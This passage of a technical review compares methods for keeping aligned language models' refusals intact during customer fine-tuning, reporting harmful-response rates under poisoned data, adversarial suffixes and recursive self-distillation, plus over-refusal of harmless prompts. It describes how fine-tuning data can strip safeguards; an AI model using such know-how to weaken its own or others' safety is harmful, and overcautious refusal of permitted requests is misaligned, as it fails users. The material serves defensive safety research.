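The KL term uses the aligned model's predictions of what should come next after the customer's own text, even when that text is harmful. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that such text may weaken the aligned model's tendency to refuse, and so weaken the signal it gives the student. Their method also uses predictions that the aligned model makes without the customer's prompt.

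A test by Peng and colleagues suggests that an aligned teacher can't reliably show the student how to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. They gave models AdvBench requests followed by the opening of a compliant answer. The original aligned model, which serves as the teacher, produced a harmful answer 86.7% of the time. The student trained with STAR-DSS and safety data did so 55.6% of the time.

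Much of STAR-DSS's protection may therefore come from giving harmful text less weight, with the teacher adding a smaller correction. Setting λ_KL to zero would test this, but the lowest value Peng and colleagues tried was 0.25. With maths problems, p = 0.05 and no safety data, the HEx-PHI rate was 17.9% at 0.25, 14.6% at 0.5, 16.1% at 1 and 28.8% at 2. Maths accuracy stayed between 35.3% and 36.4%. They chose 0.5 from this comparison, so the 14.6% in the main results is slightly optimistic, but even the highest rate was about half the filter's 58.2%. The paper doesn't explain why raising λ_KL above 0.5, which ties the student more closely to the aligned model, made it more harmful.

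### Computation, task accuracy and over-refusal

Smaller chunks follow changes within an answer more closely but need more guard runs. On answers with the misleading ending, the HEx-PHI rate was 26.4% with one-token chunks, 29.4% with five and 34.9% with fifteen. On eight A40 GPUs, the 2-billion-parameter guard took 72 seconds to score 100 maths examples with one-token chunks and 15 seconds with five-token chunks. At that speed, 10,000 examples would take two hours with one-token chunks and 25 minutes with five-token chunks. The provider can store the scores and reuse them throughout training, but it also has to run the aligned model to calculate the KL term.

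Newer guards could remove most of the scoring overhead. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores every partial answer in a single pass, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that classifies each token as it arrives.

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much larger loss of task accuracy in a test of STAR-DSS against its own method, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with p = 0.1. It also tested BDS, which uses safety data to learn a weight for each whole example. The figures are task accuracy in percent, except for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o rated answer quality out of 100.

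| Customer's task | Ordinary fine-tuning | STAR-DSS | BDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 92.4 | 85.8 | 91.6 |
| News articles (AG News) | 83.0 | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 72.1 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 74.8 | 74.0 | 73.1 |

STAR-DSS kept the harmful-response rate between 1.2% and 1.7% on all four tasks, and BDS kept it between 1.6% and 4.0%. But STAR-DSS lost 6.6 points on film reviews and 10.9 on news articles. The model scored 70.6% on film reviews before any fine-tuning, so STAR-DSS gained about 15 of the 22 points available. On Mistral-7B, film-review accuracy was 60.8% with STAR-DSS, 94.4% with BDS and 95.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues don't state which guard or settings they used for STAR-DSS, so poor tuning may explain part of the loss. Still, BDS did nearly as well on safety without scoring tokens, at least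 on data not written to deceive a guard.

Peng and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, and their benchmarks of general knowledge, science questions and maths don't measure it. This matters because several of their students were less harmful than the starting model, which may mean they also refuse more harmless prompts.

When the guard wrongly gives a harmless answer a low score, STAR-DSS keeps the student close to the aligned model on that text. This is less drastic than deleting the example, as Ref-Teacher's filter does. But the student also keeps any excessive caution the aligned model had, so it may still refuse questions the customer wants answered.

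## Self-distillation fine-tuning: the aligned model rewrites the customer's data

STAR-DSS leaves the customer's text as it is and varies how strongly the student imitates it. An earlier method changes the text. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had an aligned model rewrite each of the customer's answers in its own words, and then fine-tuned the same model on the rewritten answers. They called the method self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, because one model is both the teacher that writes the targets and the student that learns them. The provider needs no safety data, guard model or separately trained teacher. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples.)

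### How the rewriting works

For a prompt x with a reference answer y, SDFT has three steps:

1. The aligned model receives both x and y, with an instruction to use the reference answer as a guide and write its own response. Its output is the rewrite ỹ.
2. A program checks the rewrite. For maths problems, it compares the final answer in ỹ with the one in y. If they match, ỹ becomes the training target y′. If they don't, the program keeps the original, so y′ = y.
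3. The provider fine-tunes the model on x and y′ in the ordinary way. The prompt no longer includes the reference answer, so the model has to learn to answer without it.

The student therefore learns from the teacher's text as hard labels, whereas dark experience replay, covered in the next section, matches the teacher's logits.

In one GSM8K problem, Lisa, Jack and Tommy earned $60 washing cars. Lisa earned half of the total, and Tommy earned half as much as Lisa. The task is to find how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The original answer gives one calculation per line: $30 for Lisa, $15 for Tommy and a difference of $15. The aligned model rewrites this answer in the phrasing it tends to use. The rewrite opens with "Here is the response:", puts the same calculations into two sentences and gives 15 as the answer. The program finds 15 in both versions, so the rewrite replaces the original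 in the training data. If the model had arrived at 30, the original would have been kept.

Checking the final number doesn't catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and many tasks have no final number. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a rewritten explanation of Python says that a[-3] returns the last three elements of a list, when it returns only one. In another, the prompt asks for a function call as a single string, but the rewrite adds a paragraph of explanation after the call. A customer whose software ran the model's output directly couldn't use that answer.

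### Why this should preserve refusal

Yang and colleagues attribute forgetting to a "distribution gap", the difference between the text in the customer's dataset and the text the model would produce itself. With hard labels, a token to which the model already assigns high probability has little effect on training. The gradient with respect to its logit is −0.10 at a probability of 0.90, compared with −0.95 at 0.05. Text in the model's own style has more of these high-probability tokens, so training on it should change the weights less and be less likely to disturb those that support refusal, even though nothing in the rewritten data teaches the model to refuse.

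Yang and colleagues varied the proportions of original and rewritten answers in the fine-tuning data. As the share of rewrites rose, fine-tuning changed the weights less, the tuned model's replies to harmful prompts stayed closer to the starting model's, and its scores on maths, safety and general instruction-following improved.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured the gap directly using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model and equals 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the reference answers to a set of Python problems had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.69 for SDFT-style rewrites and 1.16 for answers the model wrote without seeing the reference. Fine-tuning on the reference answers cut the model's scores on other tasks by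 34.7% on average, while fine-tuning on the rewrites cut them by 5.3%. When Wu and colleagues trained on the reference answers but left the most surprising tokens, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total, out of the loss, scores on other tasks fell by only 0.2%. This supports the distribution-gap explanation, because removing the surprising tokens kept the drop small without any rewriting.

These were mostly tests of skills such as maths and coding. For refusal, the best evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, in which Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to two sets of general questions. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the datasets' original answers to the same questions. On one set, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning after the first pass through the data, but slightly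 less safe after enough passes.

Other results suggest that the size of the gap is only part of the explanation. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 study of reinforcement learning and forgetting, found that the KL divergence between the tuned and starting models, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. But Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions and measured its average score on other tasks, including two safety tests. That average fell by 34.6 points when the model trained on its own correct answers and by 28.9 when it trained on a larger model's answers, even though training on its own answers kept it closer to the starting model.

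Chen and colleagues' model wrote its answers once, before training, as in SDFT. Such answers match the model at first, but less well as training changes it. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, the models forgot little or nothing. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high as Fraser and colleagues', which may also explain why their result looks so much worse. They found that lowering the rate reduced forgetting.

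Which behaviour the text changes also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of harmless requests, reworded so that an aligned model tends to refuse them, each paired with its original helpful answer. Training on this dataset substantially weakened refusal of harmful requests in three aligned models. A customer in medicine or computer security might have many such examples. If the aligned model refused to rewrite them, SDFT could put refusals of harmless questions into the training data. This might protect safety but would increase over-refusal.

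### The 2024 results

In most of their tests, Yang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-chat, an aligned model that Meta released in 2023. The first table gives task accuracy in percent.

| Customer's task | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Function calls (OpenFunctions) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Code (MagiCoder) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |

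The researchers measured safety by giving the models harmful requests from AdvBench, first as written and then with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that make a model more likely to comply. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase. The second table gives the percentage of answers without such a phrase. For the starting model, this was 0.2% without a suffix and 11.2% with one. Alpaca, Dolly, LIMA and OpenHermes are collections of general instructions.

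| Customer's data | No suffix: ordinary | No suffix: SDFT | Suffix: ordinary | Suffix: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 34.4 |
| OpenFunctions | 1.7 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| MagiCoder | 3.3 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
| Alpaca | 13.5 | 3.8 | 47.3 | 13.8 |
| Dolly | 18.3 | 3.7 | 73.5 | 27.3 |
| LIMA | 18.7 | 5.6 | 41.9 | 21.9 |
| OpenHermes | 8.5 | 4.0 | 38.5 | 12.5 |

SDFT was safer in every comparison, with the largest gains on Alpaca and Dolly. But after SDFT on maths problems, the model still failed to refuse about one harmful request in eight, up from almost none before fine-tuning. Some of the smaller differences could be chance. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with different random seeds, its harmful-response rate varied from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case. But chance is unlikely to explain a gain on all seven datasets.

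After training on function calls, the SDFT model resisted suffixes better than the starting model did, but this result also calls for some caution. Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of suffixes, and small changes to a model's weights may stop a particular suffix from working without making the model harder to attack with a new one.

SDFT also preserved general ability. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time. This fell to 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, but was 66.7% after SDFT. Ordinary fine-tuning on function calls reduced maths accuracy from 29.4% to 21.5%, while SDFT reduced it to 29.1%. Neither method had much effect on tests of general knowledge.

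The safety gains held for a larger model and a newer one. Llama-2-13b-chat, trained on maths problems, gave harmful responses to 11.7% of prompts with suffixes after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.6% after SDFT. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on function calls, the rates were 20.2% and 3.8%. All the customer datasets were harmless, so these results don't show what would happen if a customer uploaded harmful examples. The aligned model might refuse to rewrite them, but if a program rejected the refusal as a bad rewrite, it would put the harmful original back.

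### The cost that later tests found

In Yang and colleagues' tests, SDFT seemed to barely reduce task accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, found a large drop on the same Llama 2 model. They used harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, and tested task performance on maths problems and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference.

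| | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy | 26.7 | 42.9 | 34.3 |
| Maths: harmful-response rate under attack | 9.7 | 53.0 | 38.8 |
| Summaries: ROUGE-1 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 30.9 |
| Summaries: harmful-response rate under attack | 9.7 | 69.4 | 47.3 |

SDFT reached almost the same maths accuracy in both studies, at 34.4% and 34.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 2.5 points in Yang and colleagues' test, but by 16.2 in Liu and colleagues'. SDFT may therefore have seemed to sacrifice no accuracy in 2024 because the ordinary fine-tuning it was compared with had barely improved the model's maths.

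The loss on summaries is partly due to style, since ROUGE-1 penalises a good summary that uses different words from the reference. But many customers fine-tune to get their own wording and format, which rewriting tends to remove. Liu and colleagues' own method adds the stock opening "Let's solve this problem." to every answer and mentions it in the prompt. On maths problems, it reached 40.8% accuracy and was about as safe under attack as SDFT, with a harmful-response rate of 37.6%.

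Wu and colleagues compared rewritten answers with the originals in four combinations of model and task. Rewriting gave better task scores in two and worse scores in the other two. In three of the four, the model was worse at the task after fine-tuning than before.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method with the same name and abbreviation that does not use stored rewrites. The teacher still sees the reference answer, but the student does not, and it learns through on-policy distillation. On a tool-use task, this method outperformed training on answers the teacher had written in advance, which outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. It took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper's tests of earlier abilities did not include refusal.

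### When self-distillation repeats

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang reported in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026) that a model can lose its refusals by training repeatedly on its own safe answers. They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the starting models refused or answered safely. In the main version, the model answered a prompt accompanied by a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", then trained to give the same token probabilities without the cue. The updated model became the teacher for the next prompt, so one pass through the prompts took 20 rounds of self-distillation. In an on-policy version, the model answered without the cue, and the teacher scored that answer with the cue added.

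The models were Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The table shows the percentage of 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test that each model fulfilled.

| Model, cue and version | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, "Excellent", main | 80 | 26 | 94 |
| Qwen3, "Excellent", main | 120 | 31 | 97 |
| Phi-4, "I like Owls", main | 60 | 26 | 89 |
| Qwen3, "I like Owls", on-policy | 400 | 31 | 73 |

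Simply adding the cues to a prompt did not make the starting models more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that repetition amplifies the shift. With the cue "Do not help with my request", harmfulness fell or stayed about the same. SafeSteer and OPSA, discussed later, give the teacher a safety instruction.

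These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the researchers excluded models that often wrote gibberish, then picked the stage of training at which each model was most harmful on a separate set of questions. The effect grew with size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest became safer, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the largest fulfilled rose by 64 percentage points.

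This failure probably doesn't affect a single round of SDFT, because the aligned model writes every target before training begins, so the teacher never changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two similar arrangements. When they fine-tuned the starting models on the first set of 20 safe answers, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly. When they repeated the distillation but kept the original model as the teacher, compliance didn't rise. However, these answers were mostly refusals, so the tests don't show that one round on a customer's maths problems or support conversations is safe.

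The finding matters more for customers who retune weekly or daily. If each new model rewrote the next batch of data, the teacher would drift from round to round. Ordinary customer data might not cause the failure, since randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't. But harmless prompts that the researchers selected for their predicted effect on refusal raised Qwen3's rate from 31% to 83%. A provider could reduce the risk by having the original aligned model rewrite every batch. It would also need to test refusal after each job, because the misaligned models did as well as before on maths and instruction-following.

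## Dark experience replay: matching the aligned model's stored outputs

SDFT changes the customer's answers so that training on them disturbs the model less. Dark experience replay leaves those answers unchanged and adds a small set of safety prompts for which the provider has recorded the aligned model's logits. While the student learns the customer's task, it must also keep reproducing those logits. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum et al., December 2025) compared this method with several other remedies for forgetting, including learning without forgetting, which uses the same teacher but applies it to the customer's own prompts.

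### Refusal as an earlier task

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on a series of tasks without losing what it learned from earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning as the second. This let them borrow methods developed mostly for image classifiers.

Many of those methods assume that the data for the old task is gone. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) taught an image classifier new categories without access to the pictures it had first learned from, so they used the new pictures both to teach the new categories and to preserve the old ones. But a provider that did its own safety training still has the safety data and can replay some of it during fine-tuning.

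### The two losses

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced dark experience replay for image classifiers. Alssum and colleagues' version for language models minimises this loss:

L_DER = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ from customer [ CE(f_θ(x), y) ] + λ · E₍ₓ,𝓏₎ from buffer [ ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² ]

The first term is the cross-entropy on the customer's examples. In the second term, the buffer is the stored set of safety examples, f_θ(x) is the student's logits on one of them, and z is the logits the aligned model produced for it before customer fine-tuning. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of logits, and λ sets its weight.

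Buzzega and colleagues started from the KL divergence between the old model's outputs and the new one's. They note that, under mild assumptions, minimising it is equivalent to minimising the distance between the two models' logits. They chose to match logits because softmax discards some information. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The two penalties still push the student differently when it is far from the teacher. The next table shows this for the earlier example, in which the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and the student prefers "Sure", with the logarithms of the probabilities as logits.

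| | "I" | "Sure" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | −0.11 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Student's logit | −1.20 | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| Gradient with KL divergence | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Gradient with squared distance | −2.20 | +4.97 | +1.39 |

The gradient's proportions matter more than its overall size, because λ can compensate for the size. KL divergence gives almost no weight to the third column, where both models assign low probabilities, while squared distance gives it substantial weight. Nearly every token in a real vocabulary is unlikely at any position, so matching logits trains the student to reproduce the teacher's whole ranking of tokens, including those neither model is likely to write.

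Buzzega and colleagues recorded logits throughout training, so their stored targets came from many past versions of the model, whereas Alssum and colleagues took all of theirs from the aligned model. The teacher therefore can't drift the way it did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' repeated self-distillation. The provider also doesn't have to run the teacher during fine-tuning and can use one buffer for every customer of the same model. The drawback is storage. With LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, storing logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each would take 800 million numbers, or about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

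Learning without forgetting has no buffer. In Alssum and colleagues' version, the second term compares the two models' hidden states, meaning their internal activations, on the customer's examples:

L_LwF = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ from customer [ CE(f_θ(x), y) ] + λ · Eₓ from customer [ D(h_θ(x), h_aligned(x)) ]

Here h_θ and h_aligned are the hidden states of the student and the aligned model, and D measures the distance between them. Li and Hoiem's original method instead compared output probabilities, softened with a temperature of 2.

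Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new data may be a poor sample of the old task. This is a serious problem for preserving refusal, because a file of maths problems contains no requests for bomb-making instructions. With clean data, learning without forgetting can protect refusal only indirectly, by limiting how much the model changes while it learns maths.

### Results with harmless data

Alssum and colleagues first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half were harmful prompts with detailed refusals, and half were harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the aligned model on 5,000 maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film reviews (SST2) or 10,000 Python tasks. The buffer was 5% the size of the customer's file, so it held 250 examples each for maths and reviews, and 500 for code.

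The table gives the harmful-response rate and then task accuracy, both in percent. The harmful-response rate is an average over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
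| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Model merging (MagMax) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

When the model was fine-tuned on maths problems, replay almost eliminated harmful responses. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which is 14 of the 500 test problems and could easily be due to chance. But replay was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in nine of the paper's ten comparisons across tasks, models and poison ratios, so it probably does reduce accuracy slightly.

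The other methods show which parts of the design matter. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) uses no teacher outputs and penalises changes to the weights that were most important for safety. It left the harmful-response rate on maths at 44.8% and cut code accuracy by more than half. After fine-tuning, MagMax merges the changes from both stages of training by keeping the larger change to each weight, so the customer's task can overwrite a safety change wherever it moved a weight further. Refresh Learning also replays safety examples, and adds a step that unlearns some of what the model has stored. It was the safest method but lost 8.1 points on film reviews.

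A-GEM did as well as dark experience replay on clean data, at slightly less cost in accuracy. It calculates the gradient g on the customer's examples and the gradient s on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g · s / s · s) s

The remaining update g′ is perpendicular to s, so a small step along it should barely change the error on those safety examples.

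### When the customer's data contain harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues then replaced a tenth of each customer file with harmful prompts and answers from BeaverTails. Replay reduced the harmful-response rate from 76.7% to 2.3% with the maths file, from 78.3% to 5.9% with film reviews, and from 86.9% to 1.7% with code. Maths accuracy was 20.8%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the same maths file, replay reduced the harmful-response rate from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B, and Gemma's accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

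These results are more reassuring than Ref-Teacher's BeaverTails tests in one respect, because the stored prompts, the poison and the test prompts all came from different datasets. The student was therefore not simply recalling refusals to familiar questions.

A-GEM no longer matched dark experience replay, with harmful-response rates of 16.6% on maths, 15.0% on reviews and 6.8% on code. Alssum and colleagues point out that gradient projection works poorly when two objectives contradict each other, as refusing and complying do. Projection also only removes the part of an update that opposes safety. Dark experience replay pulls the student back whenever it has moved away from the stored logits, so it can repair damage from earlier steps.

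The method closest to replay in performance was *Lisa* (2024), an older method that also uses safety data. It alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, typically with 100 steps on the former for every 900 on the latter, and penalises large weight changes. On LLaMA2-7B, Lisa's harmful-response rates were 1.8%, 6.6% and 1.2%, lower than replay's on two of the three tasks. Replay's advantage was clearer on Mistral, where Lisa's harmful-response rate was 19.5%, and in code accuracy, where replay reached 19.5% and Lisa 17.1%.

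The methods separated further as the share of harmful data grew. These are the harmful-response rates on maths problems with LLaMA2-7B:

| Method | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

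Replay's rate rose slowly, and its accuracy at p = 0.3 was still 20.6%. Learning without forgetting seems to have worked at p = 0.1 and then collapsed at 0.2.

### A suspicious set of figures

The apparent success of learning without forgetting at p = 0.1 may be an error. The method's harmful-response rates in the main table for poisoned data are 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%, the same as in the table for clean data. Its accuracy on maths and film reviews is also identical, and its accuracy on code differs by one problem out of 164. For ordinary fine-tuning, dark experience replay and A-GEM, adding harmful data raised the harmful-response rate on every task.

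Separate training runs on different data would be very unlikely to agree this closely. One table may contain figures from the other, but the paper doesn't show which is right. The comparison across poison ratios lists 2.8% instead of 2.7% for clean maths data, but this doesn't identify the correct table either.

If the clean figures ended up in the poisoned table, we don't know how learning without forgetting performed on LLaMA2-7B at p = 0.1, and the sudden collapse at 0.2 might be a steadier decline. The harmful-response rates for learning without forgetting on other models, 12.5% on Mistral and 11.1% on Gemma, give some reason to suspect this.

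### Why learning without forgetting collapsed

The failure at p = 0.2 and 0.3 doesn't depend on the doubtful figures. Alssum and colleagues say it happens because distillation is known to be difficult when the student's training data differ greatly from the teacher's. They cite *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), which found that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to do so.

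That study offers only partial support. Stanton and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers. In one experiment, training could not find weights that matched the teacher when the student's initial weights were far from the teacher's, but agreement reached nearly 100% when they were close enough. Alssum and colleagues' student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, so this finding gives their explanation little support. A second finding fits better. When Stanton and colleagues heavily altered the training images, agreement on those images fell to as low as 60%. But their students were trained only to match the teacher, while a student under learning without forgetting is also trained on the customer's answers.

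That second goal suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the customer's file pairs a request for malware with working code. The cross-entropy term trains the student, at full weight, to write the code, while the teacher term trains it to process the same text as the aligned model would. Training can't fully satisfy both terms, and each additional harmful example adds to the pressure to comply. STAR-DSS also applies its teacher to the customer's text, but it reduces the weight of the harmful answer.

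The teacher's signal on such an example may also be weak. After the first few tokens, the aligned model is partway through a harmful answer, and Peng and colleagues found that an aligned model usually continues such answers. Matching its hidden states on those later tokens therefore does little to teach refusal. Dark experience replay instead takes the teacher's signal from safety examples that the customer can't alter.

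Replay also shows the student each stored example many times. Three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of five make 3,000 updates. If each update replayed just one stored example, the student would see each of the 250 about 12 times, but each harmful example in the customer's file only three times. At p = 0.3, it would train 3,000 times on matching the aligned model's outputs and 4,500 times on complying with harmful requests, a much more even ratio than the set sizes of 250 and 1,500 suggest.

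Still, the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of prompts caused the difference, because one method matches logits and the other matches hidden states. A cleaner test would match logits on the customer's prompts, or hidden states on the safety prompts.

Using a teacher on the customer's data does not always fail. Goel and colleagues tested an existing form of constrained fine-tuning, which keeps the student close to the aligned model with a penalty of fixed strength. After training on 300 harmful examples alone, five models had harmful-response rates between 4.3% and 14.0%. They argue that fixed penalties are generally either too weak against harmful data or too damaging to performance on the customer's task. Learning without forgetting shows signs of both problems, as it collapsed at p = 0.2 on LLaMA2-7B and reduced Mistral's maths accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%. Ham and colleagues found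 a similar loss of task performance with LDIFS, which penalises changes in a model's internal features.

### The cost in over-refusal

Alssum and colleagues tested over-refusal at p = 0.1 on three sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The figures are the average percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
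| Learning without forgetting | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Dark experience replay | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Lisa | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scores well here because the model complies with almost everything. After training on maths, the replay model refuses about one in seven of these prompts, which would matter to a hospital or a security company. The figures for learning without forgetting look far better, but they may have come from the clean runs if its harmful-response rates did.

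Alssum and colleagues suggest that models trained with replay or Lisa refuse more because both methods use extra safety data during fine-tuning, which can make a model more sensitive to anything that resembles a harmful request. The contents of the buffer could also contribute. In Refresh Learning, the stored examples were unsafe prompts paired with refusals. If the buffer for dark experience replay had the same contents, it would include no examples that train the student to answer harmless prompts that sound harmful.

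Replay may also preserve over-refusal that the aligned model already had. Its targets are the aligned model's outputs, so a teacher that refused 14% of these prompts would tend to produce a student that did the same. The over-refusal table has no row for the aligned model, so it can't show how much of the refusal is new. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separated logit matching from training on refusal examples and found that matching alone kept over-refusal fairly close to the starting model's.

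On this reading, the low figure for learning without forgetting reflects less well on the method. Its teacher is given mostly maths problems, so it does little to preserve the aligned model's caution on borderline prompts. The student could lose that caution while still refusing the most obviously harmful requests.

### How many examples to store, and where to get them

A provider needs few stored examples. On maths problems with p = 0.1, the harmful-response rate was 2.3% with 250 examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. With 50, the customer's file contained ten harmful examples for every stored one. Accuracy was 21.8% with 50 examples and 20.8% with 250, a difference of five test problems. Alssum and colleagues varied the buffer size only at p = 0.1, so 50 examples might not be enough against a more heavily poisoned file. They also didn't report over-refusal for the smaller buffers.

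The quality of the examples may matter more than their number. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that mixing safety examples into fine-tuning doesn't reliably preserve refusal when the model is trained again. Its explanation is that formulaic refusals teach one narrow response to many different prompts, and that later training easily overwrites that response. Alssum and colleagues may therefore have benefited from the detailed refusals in their data, although they didn't compare them with shorter ones.

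A platform that hosts other companies' models usually has no access to the original safety data, and using a public dataset instead can make a model less safe. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five harmless tasks and measured an average harmful-response rate of 6.3%. The rate rose to 31.6% when a tenth of the training data came from the public safety dataset BeaverTails, but fell to 3.6% with Aegis, another public safety dataset.

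Fang and colleagues then had the model write its own safety prompts and answer them. They used a guard model to find unsafe answers and revised those before training, which reduced the harmful-response rate to 0.6%. They also tested the approach on OLMo2, whose training data is public. The harmful-response rate was 0.5% with synthetic examples and 0.6% with the original safety data. The students in these experiments learned from the text of the answers, but a platform could use the same prompts to fill a buffer with logits. It would need to check the aligned model's answers first, because dark experience replay would preserve any harmful answers along with the refusals.

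## Refusal examples and teacher outputs compared separately

Dark experience replay brings safety prompts back into training and makes the student match the aligned model's logits on them. Either could protect refusal. A provider could instead train the student on the written refusals, as Lisa does, and would then need no teacher. In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, at Queen Mary University of London, tested training on written answers and matching logits, separately and together, on the same stored examples. Training on the written answers made one model far safer than it was at the start, but also far more likely to refuse harmless requests. Matching logits kept both of their main models close to their starting behaviour, including its faults.

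### One loss with two switches

The loss has one term for the customer's task and two optional terms for the stored safety examples:

L = CE(f_θ(X), Y) + β · CE(f_θ(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f_θ(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

X and Y are the task's prompts and answers. Xᵣ and Yᵣ are the stored prompts and their written answers, and Zᵣ contains the logits the starting model produced along those answers before fine-tuning. CE is cross-entropy, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of logits. Turning β and α on or off gives four conditions.

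| Condition | β | α | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | |
| Examples alone | 1 | 0 | Experience replay |
| Logits alone | 0 | 1 | Dark experience replay |
| Both | 1 | 1 | DER++ |

Training on the written answers can make the student safer than its starting model, because they are hard labels and keep pushing it towards certainty. Matching logits pulls the student back to the starting model's own probabilities, so its safety mostly stays at the starting level.

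The buffer held 500 examples from WildJailbreak: 350 harmful prompts with refusals, and 150 harmless prompts, worded to resemble attacks, with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the starting model had refused and harmless prompts that it had answered.

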